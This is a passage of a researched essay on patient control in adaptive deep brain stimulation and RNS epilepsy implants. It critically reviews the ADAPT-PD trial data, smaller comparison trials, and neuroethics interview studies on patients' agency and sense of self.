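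The finer controls depend on the clinician. Patients can switch between groups of settings if the clinician has prepared more than one. They can also raise or lower stimulation for each side of the body if the clinician allows it, and a "revert" button undoes their changes. The handbook doesn't make clear whether these adjustments work while adaptive mode is running. The FDA says any adjustment has to stay within limits the clinician has set.

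Patients can also record events, such as taking a pill, and the app stores the current settings with each one.

All of this requires the handset and communicator to be charged. Medtronic staffs its patient helpline only on weekdays, from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. US Central time, so a patient who starts falling on a Friday evening may have to manage with whatever options the clinician made available in the app.

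RNS gives patients much less control. NeuroPace's *RNS® System Patient Manual* (2025) describes a magnet that patients can swipe over the implant for a count of three to save a recording. Holding the magnet in place stops stimulation until it is moved away. The doctor can disable this stop function, leaving the patient no way to stop stimulation without the doctor.

| Control | Percept with adaptive DBS | RNS |
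| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch stimulation off | Yes | Only while holding the magnet in place, and only if the doctor allows it |
| Return to continuous stimulation | Yes, at a level the clinician has set | Does not apply |
| Choose between programs | If the clinician has prepared them | No |
| Adjust the strength within limits | If the clinician allows it; unclear while adaptive mode is running | No |
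| Change the limits | No | No |
| Mark an event | If the clinician has set it up | Yes, by swiping the magnet |

RNS patients cannot make the detector less sensitive or ask for an extra burst. According to NeuroPace's *RNS® System Programming Manual* (2026), clinicians prepare new settings on a password-protected system and load them by holding a wand within about an inch of the implant. The company recommends visits roughly every three months once stimulation has begun.

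The lack of control probably matters less for RNS than it would for Parkinson's disease. Patients don't normally feel the bursts, so they have little basis for judging any one of them. They can judge whether they have had fewer seizures over several months, and they can discuss that at an appointment.

Still, epilepsy devices can give patients more say. Vagus nerve stimulation treats seizures through a nerve in the neck. LivaNova's *VNS Therapy™ Magnet FAQs* explains that patients can use a magnet to suspend treatment or to trigger extra stimulation when a seizure occurs despite treatment.

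#### Pausing in the ADAPT-PD trial

Participants in ADAPT-PD could pause adaptation whenever they felt it wasn't working well. Stanslaski and colleagues add that participants were supposed to tell the clinician when they did, which led to an adjustment and an adverse-event report. Pausing therefore gave patients relief and researchers evidence of a problem. The handbook's instructions for pausing don't ask patients to tell anyone, so an ordinary clinic may learn of a pause only at the next visit, if the patient remembers to mention it.

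Trial participants also had a good setting to go back to, because pausing restored their previous continuous settings and the trial had accepted only people whose continuous treatment was stable. Someone who pauses after three years on adaptive DBS may go back to a level that suited them three years ago, unless their clinician has updated it.

### Benjamin Stecher's account

Benjamin Stecher, who has Parkinson's disease, had long championed adaptive DBS. In September 2026 he announced on his blog, Tomorrow Edition, that he was giving it up for now (*The Problem with Adaptive DBS*, 2026). For several weeks his device had frequently dropped to the lowest strength his clinicians allowed. He attributes this to a weak beta signal, which the algorithm treated as a sign that he needed less stimulation.

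The lowest setting suited sleep but was too weak for the day. Stecher moved more slowly than he had in a while, and his speech became noticeably more slurred. He shuffled, froze more often and fell a few times.

His second complaint was that he couldn't make minor adjustments himself in adaptive mode, as he could with continuous DBS, so he needed the clinic for every change. He could easily go back to continuous stimulation, and in the end he did. He writes that he felt guilty whenever he switched, because his clinical team had spent so many hours tuning the algorithm. Other patients may hesitate for the same reason, even when switching is easy.

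Publicity for adaptive DBS presents the loss of manual adjustment as a benefit. Medical Design Briefs' *FDA Approves Medtronic's Adaptive DBS System for Parkinson's* describes the system as "minimizing the need for patients to manually adjust stimulation". That is an advantage while the device works correctly, but Stecher wanted to adjust it because it was making mistakes.

His post also criticises the field's reliance on beta. In a reply included in the post, the neurologist Alfonso Fasano, a co-author of the ADAPT-PD methods paper, says that "aDBS is able to do more than just detect Beta frequencies" and that clinicians are learning new tricks daily now that the treatment is on the market. The approved system can follow the slower alpha rhythm as well as beta. A better signal might have stopped the drops, but Stecher still couldn't have made a small correction himself.

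#### How much weight to give it

The account is good evidence that adaptive DBS can fail this way in daily life, even for a well-informed patient with an attentive clinical team. Stecher had publicly supported the technology, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate its faults. Stimulation got stuck at its limits in the Berlin study too.

Levinson's *Patients pick Medtronic adaptive DBS over traditional technology* reports that ADAPT-PD participants preferred adaptive to continuous stimulation. But people who found neither adaptive mode acceptable had already left the trial, so this result cannot show how common that problem is.

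Stecher's post also can't establish the cause. He published no recordings and did not name his device. His signal might have drifted, his thresholds might have been too high, or his disease might have progressed. In any case, the lower limit looks like part of the problem, because it evidently didn't control his symptoms during the day. If so, his clinicians could have helped by raising it, without replacing the algorithm or the signal. He wrote the post as he switched back, so he couldn't yet report whether the falls stopped.

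### Using brain activity as the switch

A patient could also control the stimulator by deliberately producing a particular brain signal. This suits essential tremor, in which the hands shake mainly during use, because patients may need stimulation only for tasks such as drinking or writing. Researchers at the University of Washington have tested the idea with electrodes on the surface of the brain's movement area. Activity there changes when someone moves a hand or imagines moving it, and the system can use that change to turn stimulation on.

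For someone with a bad tremor, this is easier than tapping a small button on a touchscreen. It also seems to put the patient in charge, since the device responds only when the patient acts.

The philosopher Timothy Brown, who worked alongside the university's engineers, thinks that knowing whether the user is inside or outside the loop is not enough to judge whether the user can trust the device. In *Modulating Agency*, Brown (2019) divides a closed-loop stimulator into the parts that record brain activity, classify it and trigger stimulation. People other than the user design each part, and their assumptions affect what the user can do with the device.

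The patient controls the device only to the extent that the classifier correctly detects what the patient intends. Engineers have to decide how large a change in brain activity must be before it counts as a command. If they set the threshold too high, the patient may sit with a full cup, imagining the movement again and again while nothing happens. If they set it too low, stimulation may come on when the patient merely thinks about waving to a neighbour.

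Deliberate control also takes attention, which is tolerable while drinking a cup of tea but would be exhausting for a condition that needs treatment all day. It would not have suited Stecher, who wanted to make an occasional correction and then forget about the device.

### When stimulation changes the patient's judgement

The main argument against unlimited control is that stimulation can make people want more of it. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode implanted in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that her case established that people could become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

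According to the passage from the paper quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), continuous stimulation at 75% of the maximum heightened the pleasure, and she often added short bursts at full strength. A lower maximum would have prevented those bursts, but it might not have ended the compulsion, because she also found the steady stimulation at 75% pleasurable.

This was one patient, and her electrode was in a different place from those used for Parkinson's disease, so her case is weak evidence of how often this would happen with adaptive DBS. Most people who want to turn up their stimulation because they can't get out of a chair are not in her position. But her case does show that a patient's repeated choice of a setting doesn't always mean the setting is good for them.

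Stimulation can also alter judgement without producing a craving. *Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a 28-year-old man who became hypomanic, meaning abnormally elated and overactive, when his doctors stimulated through one contact. The hypomania got worse at 3 volts or more and subsided when they turned the stimulation down to 1 volt. If he had controlled the voltage himself, he would have had to decide whether to turn it down while he was hypomanic.

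The FDA lists hypomania and disinhibition among the possible effects of DBS for Parkinson's disease too. It also lists apathy and confusion. An apathetic patient may not bother to press the pause button, and a confused one may not work out how. So a clinician can't assume that a patient who never overrides the device is happy with it.

### Controls that answer both worries

A good control would have let Stecher get through the day without giving the woman in the 1986 report unlimited stimulation. No single design does both well, but several could work together.

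*Bounded adjustment* is the most useful option for a patient like Stecher. Suppose an adaptive device can move between 2.0 and 3.0 mA and keeps dropping to 2.0. The patient could raise the lower limit to 2.4 mA for six hours, and it would return to 2.0 in time for sleep. The device would still adapt, and the current would never exceed the 3.0 mA that the clinician had approved. The patient might still get too much stimulation after taking a pill and develop dyskinesia, so the app should let the patient cancel the change at once.

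Clinicians may already be able to offer a cruder form of control by preparing two or three continuous programs at different strengths. The patient could choose among these fixed levels, but the stimulation would no longer adapt.

A *delay* protects against impulses. The device could wait until the next day before applying a request for stronger stimulation, and ask the patient to confirm it. That makes sense for electrodes that affect mood or reward, but not for someone who is frozen in a doorway and needs help immediately. It also won't stop a person who wants the same thing every day. Letting patients reduce stimulation immediately isn't always safe either, because emergencies can follow when it stops. The delay therefore has to suit the disease and the part of the brain being stimulated, rather than follow one rule for every DBS patient.

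A *time limit* addresses compulsive use more directly. LivaNova tells patients they can use the magnet for extra stimulation as often as they like, but not continuously for more than eight hours, because heavy use drains the battery and could harm the nerve. This instruction relies on the patient's restraint, which compulsive use undermines. For electrodes that can produce intense pleasure, the implant itself should enforce the limit.

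*Automatic fallback* helps people who don't notice a problem or can't act on it. According to its patient manual, NeuroPace's RNS device is designed to turn itself off if it delivers too much current. An adaptive stimulator could return to continuous stimulation when its signal becomes unusable.

It is hard to decide when the signal is unusable. A device that stays at its lower limit all morning may have lost the signal, or the patient may be having a good morning. Switching to a stronger continuous setting on a good morning could cause the side effects that adaptive DBS is meant to avoid. I would have the device check with the patient before switching. After several waking hours at either limit, the app could show a prompt to confirm that the patient feels well, with an option to pause adaptation. If nobody responds, it could alert the clinic or a relative the patient has chosen.

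Whatever the design, the clinic should see a record of each override. A single pause may mean nothing, but if a patient raises the lower limit every morning, the clinician probably set it too low. The clinician can then make the change permanent, after checking that the patient wants it to relieve symptoms and not because they have come to crave stimulation.

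## Judging from trials whether patients benefit

Clinicians can learn from overrides and recordings how one patient is doing, but they need a trial to find out whether people generally do better on adaptive than on continuous DBS. The largest trial so far is ADAPT-PD, which Medtronic sponsored. Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* that adaptive DBS was "tolerable, effective, and safe" in people who had already been stable on continuous DBS.

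### From 68 participants to 44

Doctors in the United States, Canada and Europe enrolled 68 people between December 2020 and July 2022. All the participants were stable on continuous DBS, so the trial can't show how well adaptive DBS works as a first stimulation treatment.

Participants spent a month on their usual continuous settings. Clinicians then had up to two months to set up and adjust the two adaptive modes. People who found both modes acceptable tried each for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was running. Those who tolerated only one tried that one. Afterwards they could stay on the mode they preferred for about ten more months. Continuous DBS always came first, and everyone knew when they had switched to adaptive DBS.

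Medtronic's *BrainSense™ Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)*, a summary for doctors, lists a second group of 17 people, whose leads could steer the current in a particular direction.

| Stage | Main group | Directional group | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolled | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Month on continuous DBS | 53 | 17 | 70 |
| Adaptive setup and adjustment | 52 | 16 | 68 |
| Evaluated on at least one adaptive mode | 45 | 15 | 60 |
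| Evaluated on both modes | 30 | 13 | 43 |
| Entered long-term follow-up on adaptive DBS | 44 | 15 | 59 |

Most of the conflicting published numbers arise because some reports include the second group and others don't. The *JAMA Neurology* paper covers the main group, in which 44 of 45 people chose to stay on adaptive DBS. Herrington and colleagues combined the groups in their conference abstract on programming and reported 59 of 60. Their "68 patients" are the people in either group who began adaptive setup. The main group also enrolled 68 people, but this is a coincidence.

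Koeglsperger and colleagues' review gives three figures for the number of people who continued: 40, 43 and 44. The trial's own count was 44. The 40 probably refers to a later stage, since Cleveland Clinic's *Trial: Adaptive DBS Is Tolerable, Effective and Safe* reports that 40 participants accepted extended access after the study. The review may have the 43 confused with the number who tolerated both modes across the two groups.

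Medtronic advertises that 98% of patients (44 of 45) preferred adaptive DBS. The share of patients who went on to long-term adaptive treatment is more useful to someone deciding whether to try it. That share was 85% of those who began setup (44 of 52) and 65% of everyone enrolled. The 65% might have been lower if some centres hadn't checked patients for a usable signal beforehand.

Koeglsperger and colleagues attribute the 23 departures before the evaluation to intolerance or poor signals. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ Adaptive DBS (aDBS) ADAPT-PD clinical trial overview* attributes them mainly to screening criteria and personal reasons. Medtronic's explanation fits the timing better, because only seven of the 23 left after adaptive setup had begun. But Koeglsperger and colleagues also note that anyone who went back to continuous DBS had to leave the study, which may have led a few undecided people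 to stay on adaptive DBS.

### What counted as success

For each adaptive mode, the trial would succeed if at least half of the participants kept most of their good on-time. The original rule allowed a loss of up to one standard deviation, a measure of how widely results are spread. The researchers later added a limit of two hours a day. By that limit, 91% of participants passed on dual threshold and 79% on single threshold. (Koeglsperger and colleagues attach these percentages to the original rule, but the paper's abstract ties them to the later one.)

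The new two-hour limit may have been stricter than the original rule, although choosing a limit after the fact is usually a bad sign because researchers can pick one that makes the treatment look better. Bronte-Stewart's *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, an earlier conference abstract, reported that 95% of participants had "similar" on-time with dual threshold and 92% with single threshold. If those figures used the original rule, the two-hour limit made success harder to achieve.

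The size of the permitted loss is a bigger problem. Participants averaged about 12.3 hours of good on-time a day on continuous DBS. Someone whose good on-time fell from 12.3 hours to 10.4 would have counted as a success, although Medtronic itself treats a change of more than one hour as clinically meaningful. The trial could still have succeeded if up to half of the participants had lost even more.

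Such a low bar is defensible. Patients can switch adaptive mode off, so it could be worth having even if it suited only half of them. Michal Gostkowski, who led the Cleveland Clinic's part of the trial, calls it "just another tool for patients who need it". That is a good reason to let doctors offer adaptive DBS, but it doesn't justify telling a particular patient that the new mode will work as well as the old one.

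### The hours gained and lost

Participants did better on average than the endpoint required. With dual threshold, good on-time rose by 1.3 hours a day, to 13.6, and off-time fell by 1.6 hours. With single threshold, good on-time rose by 0.6 hours and off-time fell by 0.7 hours. Bronte-Stewart's abstract gives a slightly larger gain for dual threshold, 1.4 hours, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.5, so the true average could be anywhere from about a quarter of an hour to well over two hours.

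A gain of an hour or so matters to someone who spends nearly three hours a day "off", though starting DBS for the first time often adds three to five hours. Koeglsperger and colleagues point out that doctors often see a gain of about an hour when they reprogram continuous DBS. ADAPT-PD participants needed an average of 4.1 visits to program both adaptive modes, and their continuous settings got no comparable round of adjustment, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the algorithm from that of the extra attention.

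The 15 people in the directional group gained an average of only 0.25 hours with dual threshold. The group is too small to contradict the main finding, but including it lowers the overall gain to 1.03 hours, barely above Medtronic's own cutoff for a meaningful change.

The averages also conceal many people who did worse. According to the review, good on-time was:

- better for 22 people and worse for 13 with dual threshold;
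- better for 13 people and worse for 16 with single threshold.

These counts omit 5 of the 40 people who tried dual threshold and 6 of the 35 who tried single threshold, presumably because their on-time didn't change or their diaries were incomplete. With single threshold, more people lost good on-time than gained it, so the positive average must come from some large gains.

Nobody can yet predict which patients will benefit. *Exploring Clinical and Neurophysiologic Predictors of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Response* (Herrington, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively analyzed 60 participants from both groups. Average daytime current was 0.31 milliamps lower with single threshold than with continuous DBS, and 0.20 lower with dual threshold. The size of a patient's reduction had almost no correlation with the change in good on-time (0.08 and −0.04), and reductions at night did not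 significantly predict sleep scores.

### Preferring the mode with the worse diary

About 45% of patients preferred adaptive DBS despite worse diary results. Enthusiasm for the new treatment could explain this, as could benefits that the diary didn't capture. The review adds that patients were nearly as likely to choose an adaptive mode that had scored worse as one that had scored better, which suggests a third explanation, that the diary was too noisy to show who had really done worse.

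Noise alone could account for a lot of it. Each diary covered about three days, and one bad night or late pill can change three days considerably. Bronte-Stewart's abstract gives the standard deviation of the change as 3.0 hours for dual threshold and 3.6 for single threshold. Suppose every patient truly gained the average amount, and all the spread came from good and bad days. On a bell curve, the share of patients who would still appear to do worse is:

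```
dual threshold:    Φ(−1.4 / 3.0) = 32%
single threshold:  Φ(−0.6 / 3.6) = 43%
```

The actual shares were 37% (13 of 35) and 55% (16 of 29). Patients surely differ in how they respond, so the assumption is too extreme. Still, in a diary like this, many people would appear worse off even if adaptive DBS had helped all of them. Some would also appear better off by luck, so the 22 apparent improvements with dual threshold are no more certain than the 13 apparent declines.

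The effect of expectation is harder to measure, but the trial provides some evidence. Participants did not know which adaptive mode they were using, and when Medtronic asked 28 of them which they preferred, 11 chose dual threshold, 10 chose single threshold, six had no preference and one didn't know. Participants did know whether they were receiving adaptive or continuous DBS, and almost all of them chose adaptive. Enthusiasm for the new treatment would produce this pattern, but so would both adaptive modes being better than continuous DBS.

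(The review says that 17 of 27 participants preferred dual threshold. That looks like a misreading of the long-term choices in Bronte-Stewart's abstract, where 27 people took dual threshold and 17 took single. Fifteen participants had found only one mode acceptable, so these choices don't measure preference between the modes.)

Some evidence suggests that the diary missed real benefits. Twelve good hours in two long stretches give the same total as twelve broken up by six "off" spells, but most people would prefer the first day. In the long-term phase, 66% of participants reported smaller fluctuations and 45% reported fewer side effects. But 63% also said their movement symptoms had improved, which should have shown up in the diary, and quality-of-life scores did not change.

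Noise probably explains much of the mismatch, and ADAPT-PD's data can't show how much of the rest comes from expectation and how much from unrecorded benefits. To find out, researchers would need to switch each patient between adaptive and continuous DBS several times without telling them which is running, as Oehrn and colleagues did with four men. A patient who keeps choosing the mode with worse diary results is probably getting a benefit that the diary doesn't record.

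### Tolerable, effective and safe

Koeglsperger and colleagues reach a much more cautious conclusion than the trial's. They say that the claim of equivalence rests on "post hoc endpoint adjustments" and descriptive analyses. They also object that patients and clinicians knew which treatment was being given when they rated it, and that people who tolerated adaptive DBS poorly had dropped out before the comparison. They are unlikely to be biased against ADAPT-PD, since one of them, Alfonso Fasano, also worked on it, and several have received funding or fees from Medtronic.

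In its trial overview, Medtronic lists the lack of a blinded, randomized comparison as a limitation and concedes that it "cannot conclude superiority" of adaptive DBS over continuous DBS (cDBS). The company is more optimistic in its contribution to the conference proceedings by Fleeting and colleagues, where it suggests that adaptive DBS may "enable clinical improvements above cDBS".

The reviewers also fault the safety analysis for not adjusting the event rates for time spent on treatment. A rough calculation from Medtronic's figures, with both groups combined, gives about 5 stimulation-related events per 100 patient-months before adaptive setup, while participants were still on continuous DBS. The rate rose to about 54 during setup and adjustment and was still about 38 in the evaluation month. It fell to 4 in the ten months of follow-up, by which time most of the people who had done badly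 had left, and was about 10 in the extended-access period. Problems were therefore most frequent while clinicians were finding the settings, which is also when clinicians were looking hardest for problems.

In the main group, every stimulation-related problem that arose during setup cleared up before that phase ended, except one case of insomnia. Nobody had a serious device-related event. Falls were common, and Medtronic says 93% were unrelated to adaptive stimulation because the rate matched published rates for Parkinson's disease. A group that stayed on continuous DBS over the same months would have been a much better comparison.

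"Tolerable" is fair for most people who reach setup. "Safe" is also reasonable, though 45 people are too few to reveal a rare harm. "Effective" is fair if it means that most participants kept most of the benefit they already had, but patients are likely to take it to mean "better than my present treatment", which the trial did not establish.

### Energy as the official second goal

The trial's only secondary endpoint was the electrical energy delivered by stimulation. Stanslaski and colleagues list quality of life, speech, sleep and movement scores among the "additional outcomes". Energy is an attractive endpoint because it is easy to calculate and hard for anyone's expectations to bias.

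The average reduction was 15% with single threshold and 13% with dual threshold. Koeglsperger and colleagues call these results nominal because the analysis did not correct for testing both modes. The reductions are also much smaller than the roughly 55% found in early research. That figure comes from a meta-analysis, cited in the review, of 19 studies with fewer than 15 patients each.

Battery life would have been a better endpoint for patients than energy delivered, since single-threshold stimulation met the energy endpoint but shortened battery life. Energy delivered mainly measures how the algorithm behaves, and a manufacturer can advertise a reduction in it whether or not patients' batteries last longer.

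### Comparisons outside ADAPT-PD

Two small blinded trials published in 2025 reached nearly opposite results. In *Chronic adaptive versus conventional deep brain stimulation in Parkinson’s disease*, Isaias, Marceglia and colleagues tested Newronika's AlphaDBS in 15 people, 11 of whom had used an older Medtronic stimulator until its battery ran down. The device adjusted the current once a minute according to average beta activity. Patients spent two weeks at home on adaptive stimulation and two on conventional stimulation, in random order. Adaptive stimulation gave 80% of them more benefit, and 80% chose it before learning which kind it was. Those who chose it were still using it an average of 316 days later.

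This is the best evidence that patients' preference for adaptive DBS isn't due only to its novelty. But the test lasted only two weeks, and the matching percentages may not refer to the same people.

In the other trial, adaptive DBS did worse. Hashimoto, Tanimura and Yako (2025), in *A Double-Blind, Cross-Over Pilot Study Comparing Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)*, studied nine people in Matsumoto, Japan, who had recently received Percept implants. After four months of adjustment, each had a month on adaptive and a month on continuous DBS. Compared with before surgery, daily off-time fell by 1.5 hours with adaptive DBS and 2.9 hours with continuous DBS (p = 0.05). Eight of the nine had a larger reduction with continuous DBS.

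The settings may explain part of that result. The team set the adaptive current equal to the continuous current or 20% lower, so the device could reduce stimulation but never raise it above the continuous level. In the UCSF trial by Oehrn and colleagues, the first three patients received more stimulation energy while awake in adaptive mode than in continuous mode. A fair comparison should let the adaptive device exceed the continuous level when the patient can tolerate it.

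*Chronic adaptive versus conventional DBS response patterns in Parkinson's disease* appears to report a different statistical analysis of the same nine patients. It found no significant differences and concluded that the two treatments were comparably effective. It estimated a 29.4% probability that continuous DBS had a clinically important advantage in on-time. Nine patients are too few to show that two treatments are equally good, so the safest reading is that adaptive DBS was not shown to be better.

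A longer study had no blinding or control group. Emura, Tani and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Benefits*, followed 19 patients in Osaka for a year after they switched to adaptive DBS. Sixteen stayed on it throughout. The other three used adaptive or continuous DBS as needed, an option ADAPT-PD did not capture because its patients chose a single long-term mode.

Movement scores without medication were significantly better after a year, but overall quality of life was not. The median current had risen from 2.15 to 2.42 milliamps on both sides, so stronger stimulation may have produced some of the improvement. In 9 of 31 brain hemispheres, doctors also changed the frequency the device was tracking because the signal no longer followed the patient's symptoms.

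Other comparisons are even smaller. Busch and colleagues found better well-being in an unblinded study of eight people, and the blinded home test by Louie and colleagues had three participants. The field lacks a large blinded trial in which clinicians spend as much time adjusting the continuous settings as the adaptive ones. Newronika's ADVENT trial compares the two treatments but has no results yet.

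### Counting seizures with RNS

Researchers judge RNS by how often patients have disabling seizures. This measure is much closer to what patients want than the device's own count of detections.

Fleeting and colleagues summarise a NeuroPace study of 324 people with drug-resistant focal epilepsy, in which seizures start in a particular part of the brain. Doctors at 32 American centres followed them after the device was on sale. Before treatment, the median patient had six disabling seizures a month. After three years, the median reduction in seizures was 82%, enough to take someone from six seizures a month to about one, and 42% of patients had at least six months without seizures.

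For many people, that would be a life-changing improvement. But it is hard to know how much of it to credit to the implant, because the study compared patients with their own past and had no control group. People tend to agree to brain surgery when their epilepsy is particularly bad, and some would have improved afterwards without the implant. Doctors may also have changed patients' drugs during the three years. Patients who were doing badly may have been more likely to drop out, which would make the three-year figure look better.

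Among participants with at least six months of data, 85% went six months or more without a generalized tonic-clonic seizure, the most dangerous kind, which involves the whole body. Some people with focal epilepsy rarely have these seizures, so the percentage means little without the number of participants who had them regularly before surgery.

NeuroPace's NAUTILUS trial enrolled 100 people with idiopathic generalized epilepsy, the condition for which the FDA declined to approve RNS in 2026 without more evidence. Surgeons placed electrodes in the thalamus on both sides. Researchers then randomly assigned participants to real stimulation or to a control group that received sham stimulation, without telling them which they had. The main test of benefit was the time until a participant's second generalized tonic-clonic seizure, which should be longer in the treated group if stimulation works.

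NeuroPace reported a 77% fall in severe seizures at 18 months, but that figure measures change over time, not the difference between real and sham stimulation, so it doesn't show whether the stimulation helped. Even if real stimulation clearly worked better than sham, the value of the closed loop would still be uncertain. To find out whether detecting seizures helps, researchers would have to compare RNS with an implant that delivered the same amount of stimulation on a fixed schedule.

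## Asking patients about agency and identity

Trial diaries record hours of good movement, but not whether a patient feels in charge of her life or whether her husband thinks she has become someone else. Researchers have to ask about these things, and few have. Haag and colleagues found a dedicated assessment of ethical questions in only one of the 66 clinical studies of closed-loop devices they reviewed. More than a third discussed how the illness affected patients' identity, social life or daily functioning, but hardly any examined how the device affected their identity.

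### What the questions are about

An interviewer who asks about agency and identity may want to know whether the patient feels in control, whether she acts for her own reasons, whether she feels like herself, or whether other people still see her as the same person. These questions can have different answers. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with Parkinson's disease who moves better with her implant but feels alienated from it. She can do more, but she has less sense of acting for herself. Mania can have the opposite effect, because a manic person may feel completely in control while making decisions he will reject when well.

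Patients and relatives can also disagree. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who had DBS for severe Tourette's syndrome, which causes involuntary movements and sounds. She preferred her more "normal" self after the operation, but her family worried about changes in her political and religious views.

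"Control" can mean control of one's life or control of the stimulator. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, asked 52 people with Parkinson's about both, before they had continuous DBS and again three and six months afterwards. Patients came to feel more in control of their lives but wanted less control over the stimulator's settings. The team had expected both ratings to rise.

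The team analysed the full interviews of 39 patients, who could give reasons both for and against having control. Before surgery, 54% gave reasons for wanting no control beyond an on/off switch, and by six months 77% did. Some of these patients trusted the clinical team's expertise, and others were afraid of harming themselves. The share who gave reasons for wanting the main control fell from 49% to 31%.

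So people can let someone else control the settings without feeling less in charge of their lives. But these patients gave control to a clinician they could talk to, so the finding may not apply to an algorithm.

### Out of the loop

In *Staying in the Loop*, Goering, Klein and colleagues worry that a self-adjusting device may take the person "out of the loop". They are most concerned about psychiatric treatment, because conscious control over moods and choices seems central to being an agent.

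Suppose a woman with continuous DBS for depression feels low after a quarrel with her sister. She can decide that the sadness is reasonable and leave it alone, or she can tell her psychiatrist, who may change the setting. A closed-loop device might increase the stimulation before she notices the sadness, so she would never get to make that decision.

Goering and colleagues answer the worry with a relational account of agency, in which other people help a person act as herself. A husband who spots the first signs of mania, for example, may help his wife do what she would want if she were well. On this view, depending on someone doesn't in itself reduce her agency. Goering and colleagues extend the idea to neural devices, drawing on reports from people who had ordinary DBS for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Merner and colleagues reported in 2021 that most of those patients preferred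 to leave the main control over their stimulation settings to the clinical team.

The relational account is right that needing help is not the same as losing control. But a husband can explain why he is worried, listen to his wife's answer and change his mind, and a stimulator with a fixed threshold can't. For the device to support her agency as he does, she needs a clinician who will listen and a control that lets her disagree.

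Tesink and colleagues ask a more legalistic question, whether the device itself could violate the user's rights over her own mind. Only moral agents can violate rights, so lightning that triggers a seizure does not. Most philosophers think that a moral agent needs something like consciousness and rationality, but some, such as Floridi and Sanders, require only that a system be autonomous, interactive and adaptive, and that its actions have moral consequences.

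If a device did count as a moral agent, its relation to the user would also matter. The device might be a separate agent, form a hybrid with the user, or become part of the user, so that there is only one agent. Tesink and colleagues argue that close integration would seem to rule out a violation of the user's rights, because people usually hold rights only against others.

Today's implants probably don't raise this problem. Kellmeyer and colleagues, whom Tesink's team cites, attributed moral agency to machine-learning devices so complex that even their designers could not predict what they would do. A Percept applies thresholds that a clinician entered. If it alters a patient's mood in a way she never agreed to, the clinician and the manufacturer owe her an explanation. That remains true even if she feels the device is part of her, since other people chose its settings.

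### Six people with an implant that only warned

The best-known patient reports concern the NeuroVista seizure advisory device, which did not stimulate the brain. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of its fifteen recipients, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. They asked the patients whether the device had changed who they were or made them less dependent on others, and whether anyone had commented on a change in them.

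| Patient | Sense of control | Sense of self |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | More in control; could do activities such as cricket | Not changed as a person, but more confident |
| 2 | More confident about doing things he or she would normally avoid | Saw the effects as a natural result of developing the algorithm |
| 3 | Felt she had no control | Felt different from everyone else; became depressed |
| 4 | Ignored the device | Did not see the device as "an integral part of me" |
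| 5 | More confident "in some respects" | Reported nothing |
| 6 | Felt she could do anything she wanted | "It became me" |

Four of the six patients felt more in control or more confident. The change was much greater for Patient 6. The device seemed like "an alien at first", but she later compared it to a teddy bear. She could bake and take a bath safely, she slept better, and she felt that she had found herself. A patient this attached to an implant has more to lose when it has to be removed, as NeuroVista's later was.

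She also said that nothing could stop her. Gilbert and colleagues link this to a distorted view of her own capacities. She may equally have been expressing relief after being afraid to run a bath. Someone would have had to check what she could safely do to know which explanation was right.

Patient 3 had coped with epilepsy by pretending it didn't exist. The handheld unit made that impossible, because it was "always beeping and always red". Before the implant she had felt strange only during a seizure, but afterwards she felt sick all the time. She had been depressed before and recognised the feeling when it came back.

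Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors may be justified in refusing such an implant to people who already have problems with how they see themselves in relation to their illness, at least until more is known. They argue that exclusion would not deny anyone an established treatment, because the device was experimental. But one patient's bad experience is weak evidence for turning others away. It would make sense to try changing the warnings first. The device could be set to stop beeping, to show the light only when the patient asks for it, or to turn the light red only at a higher level of risk, since a light that is red all day is useless as a warning.

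The device delivered no electrical stimulation, so stimulation can't explain any of these reactions. Living with the device and its forecasts was enough to give one woman a new sense of herself, and it seems to have helped bring back another's depression. That makes reports from people with stimulators harder to interpret. Someone who feels changed by adaptive DBS may be responding to the current, the app, having fewer symptoms, or knowing that a computer is monitoring her brain.

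Nine recipients did not give interviews, and their experiences may have differed. Gilbert and colleagues also did not speak to relatives, who might have noticed changes that the patients missed, but they recommend including close relatives in future work.

### Twelve people with RNS

Unlike the NeuroVista implant, the RNS device stimulates the brain, usually hundreds of times a day. *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy* (2021) is an ethnographic study by Haeusermann, Lechner and colleagues. They observed clinic visits at one American academic hospital and held in-depth interviews with 12 patients and their caregivers.

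Participants generally did not think the implant or its stimulation had changed patients' personalities or how they saw themselves. However, Medical Xpress' *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients' sense of self* (2021) reports that patients and families thought epilepsy itself and the drugs for it strongly affected personality.

RNS did change how patients understood their illness. The device stores recordings that the clinic can display, which gave patients and clinicians a shared vocabulary. A patient who used to say she'd had a strange week could now look at the recordings with her doctor and talk about what they showed. The researchers warn that choices about the user interface, or about what patients can do with their data, may unintentionally change how people think about their brains.

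Information from the implant influenced patients in both studies, but nobody in the RNS study seems to have had an experience like Patient 3's, possibly because RNS patients saw their recordings in the clinic, with someone there to explain them. NeuroVista's patients carried the unit that gave the warnings, and Patient 6 said it went with her even into the shower.

The RNS findings are reassuring, and the caregivers' involvement makes them more convincing than patients' reports alone would be. But the study covered a dozen patients at one hospital, using a device that most people can't feel working. According to Medical Xpress, future devices may be meant to alter behaviour or personality to treat psychiatric disorders, and the RNS study doesn't show how people would experience those.

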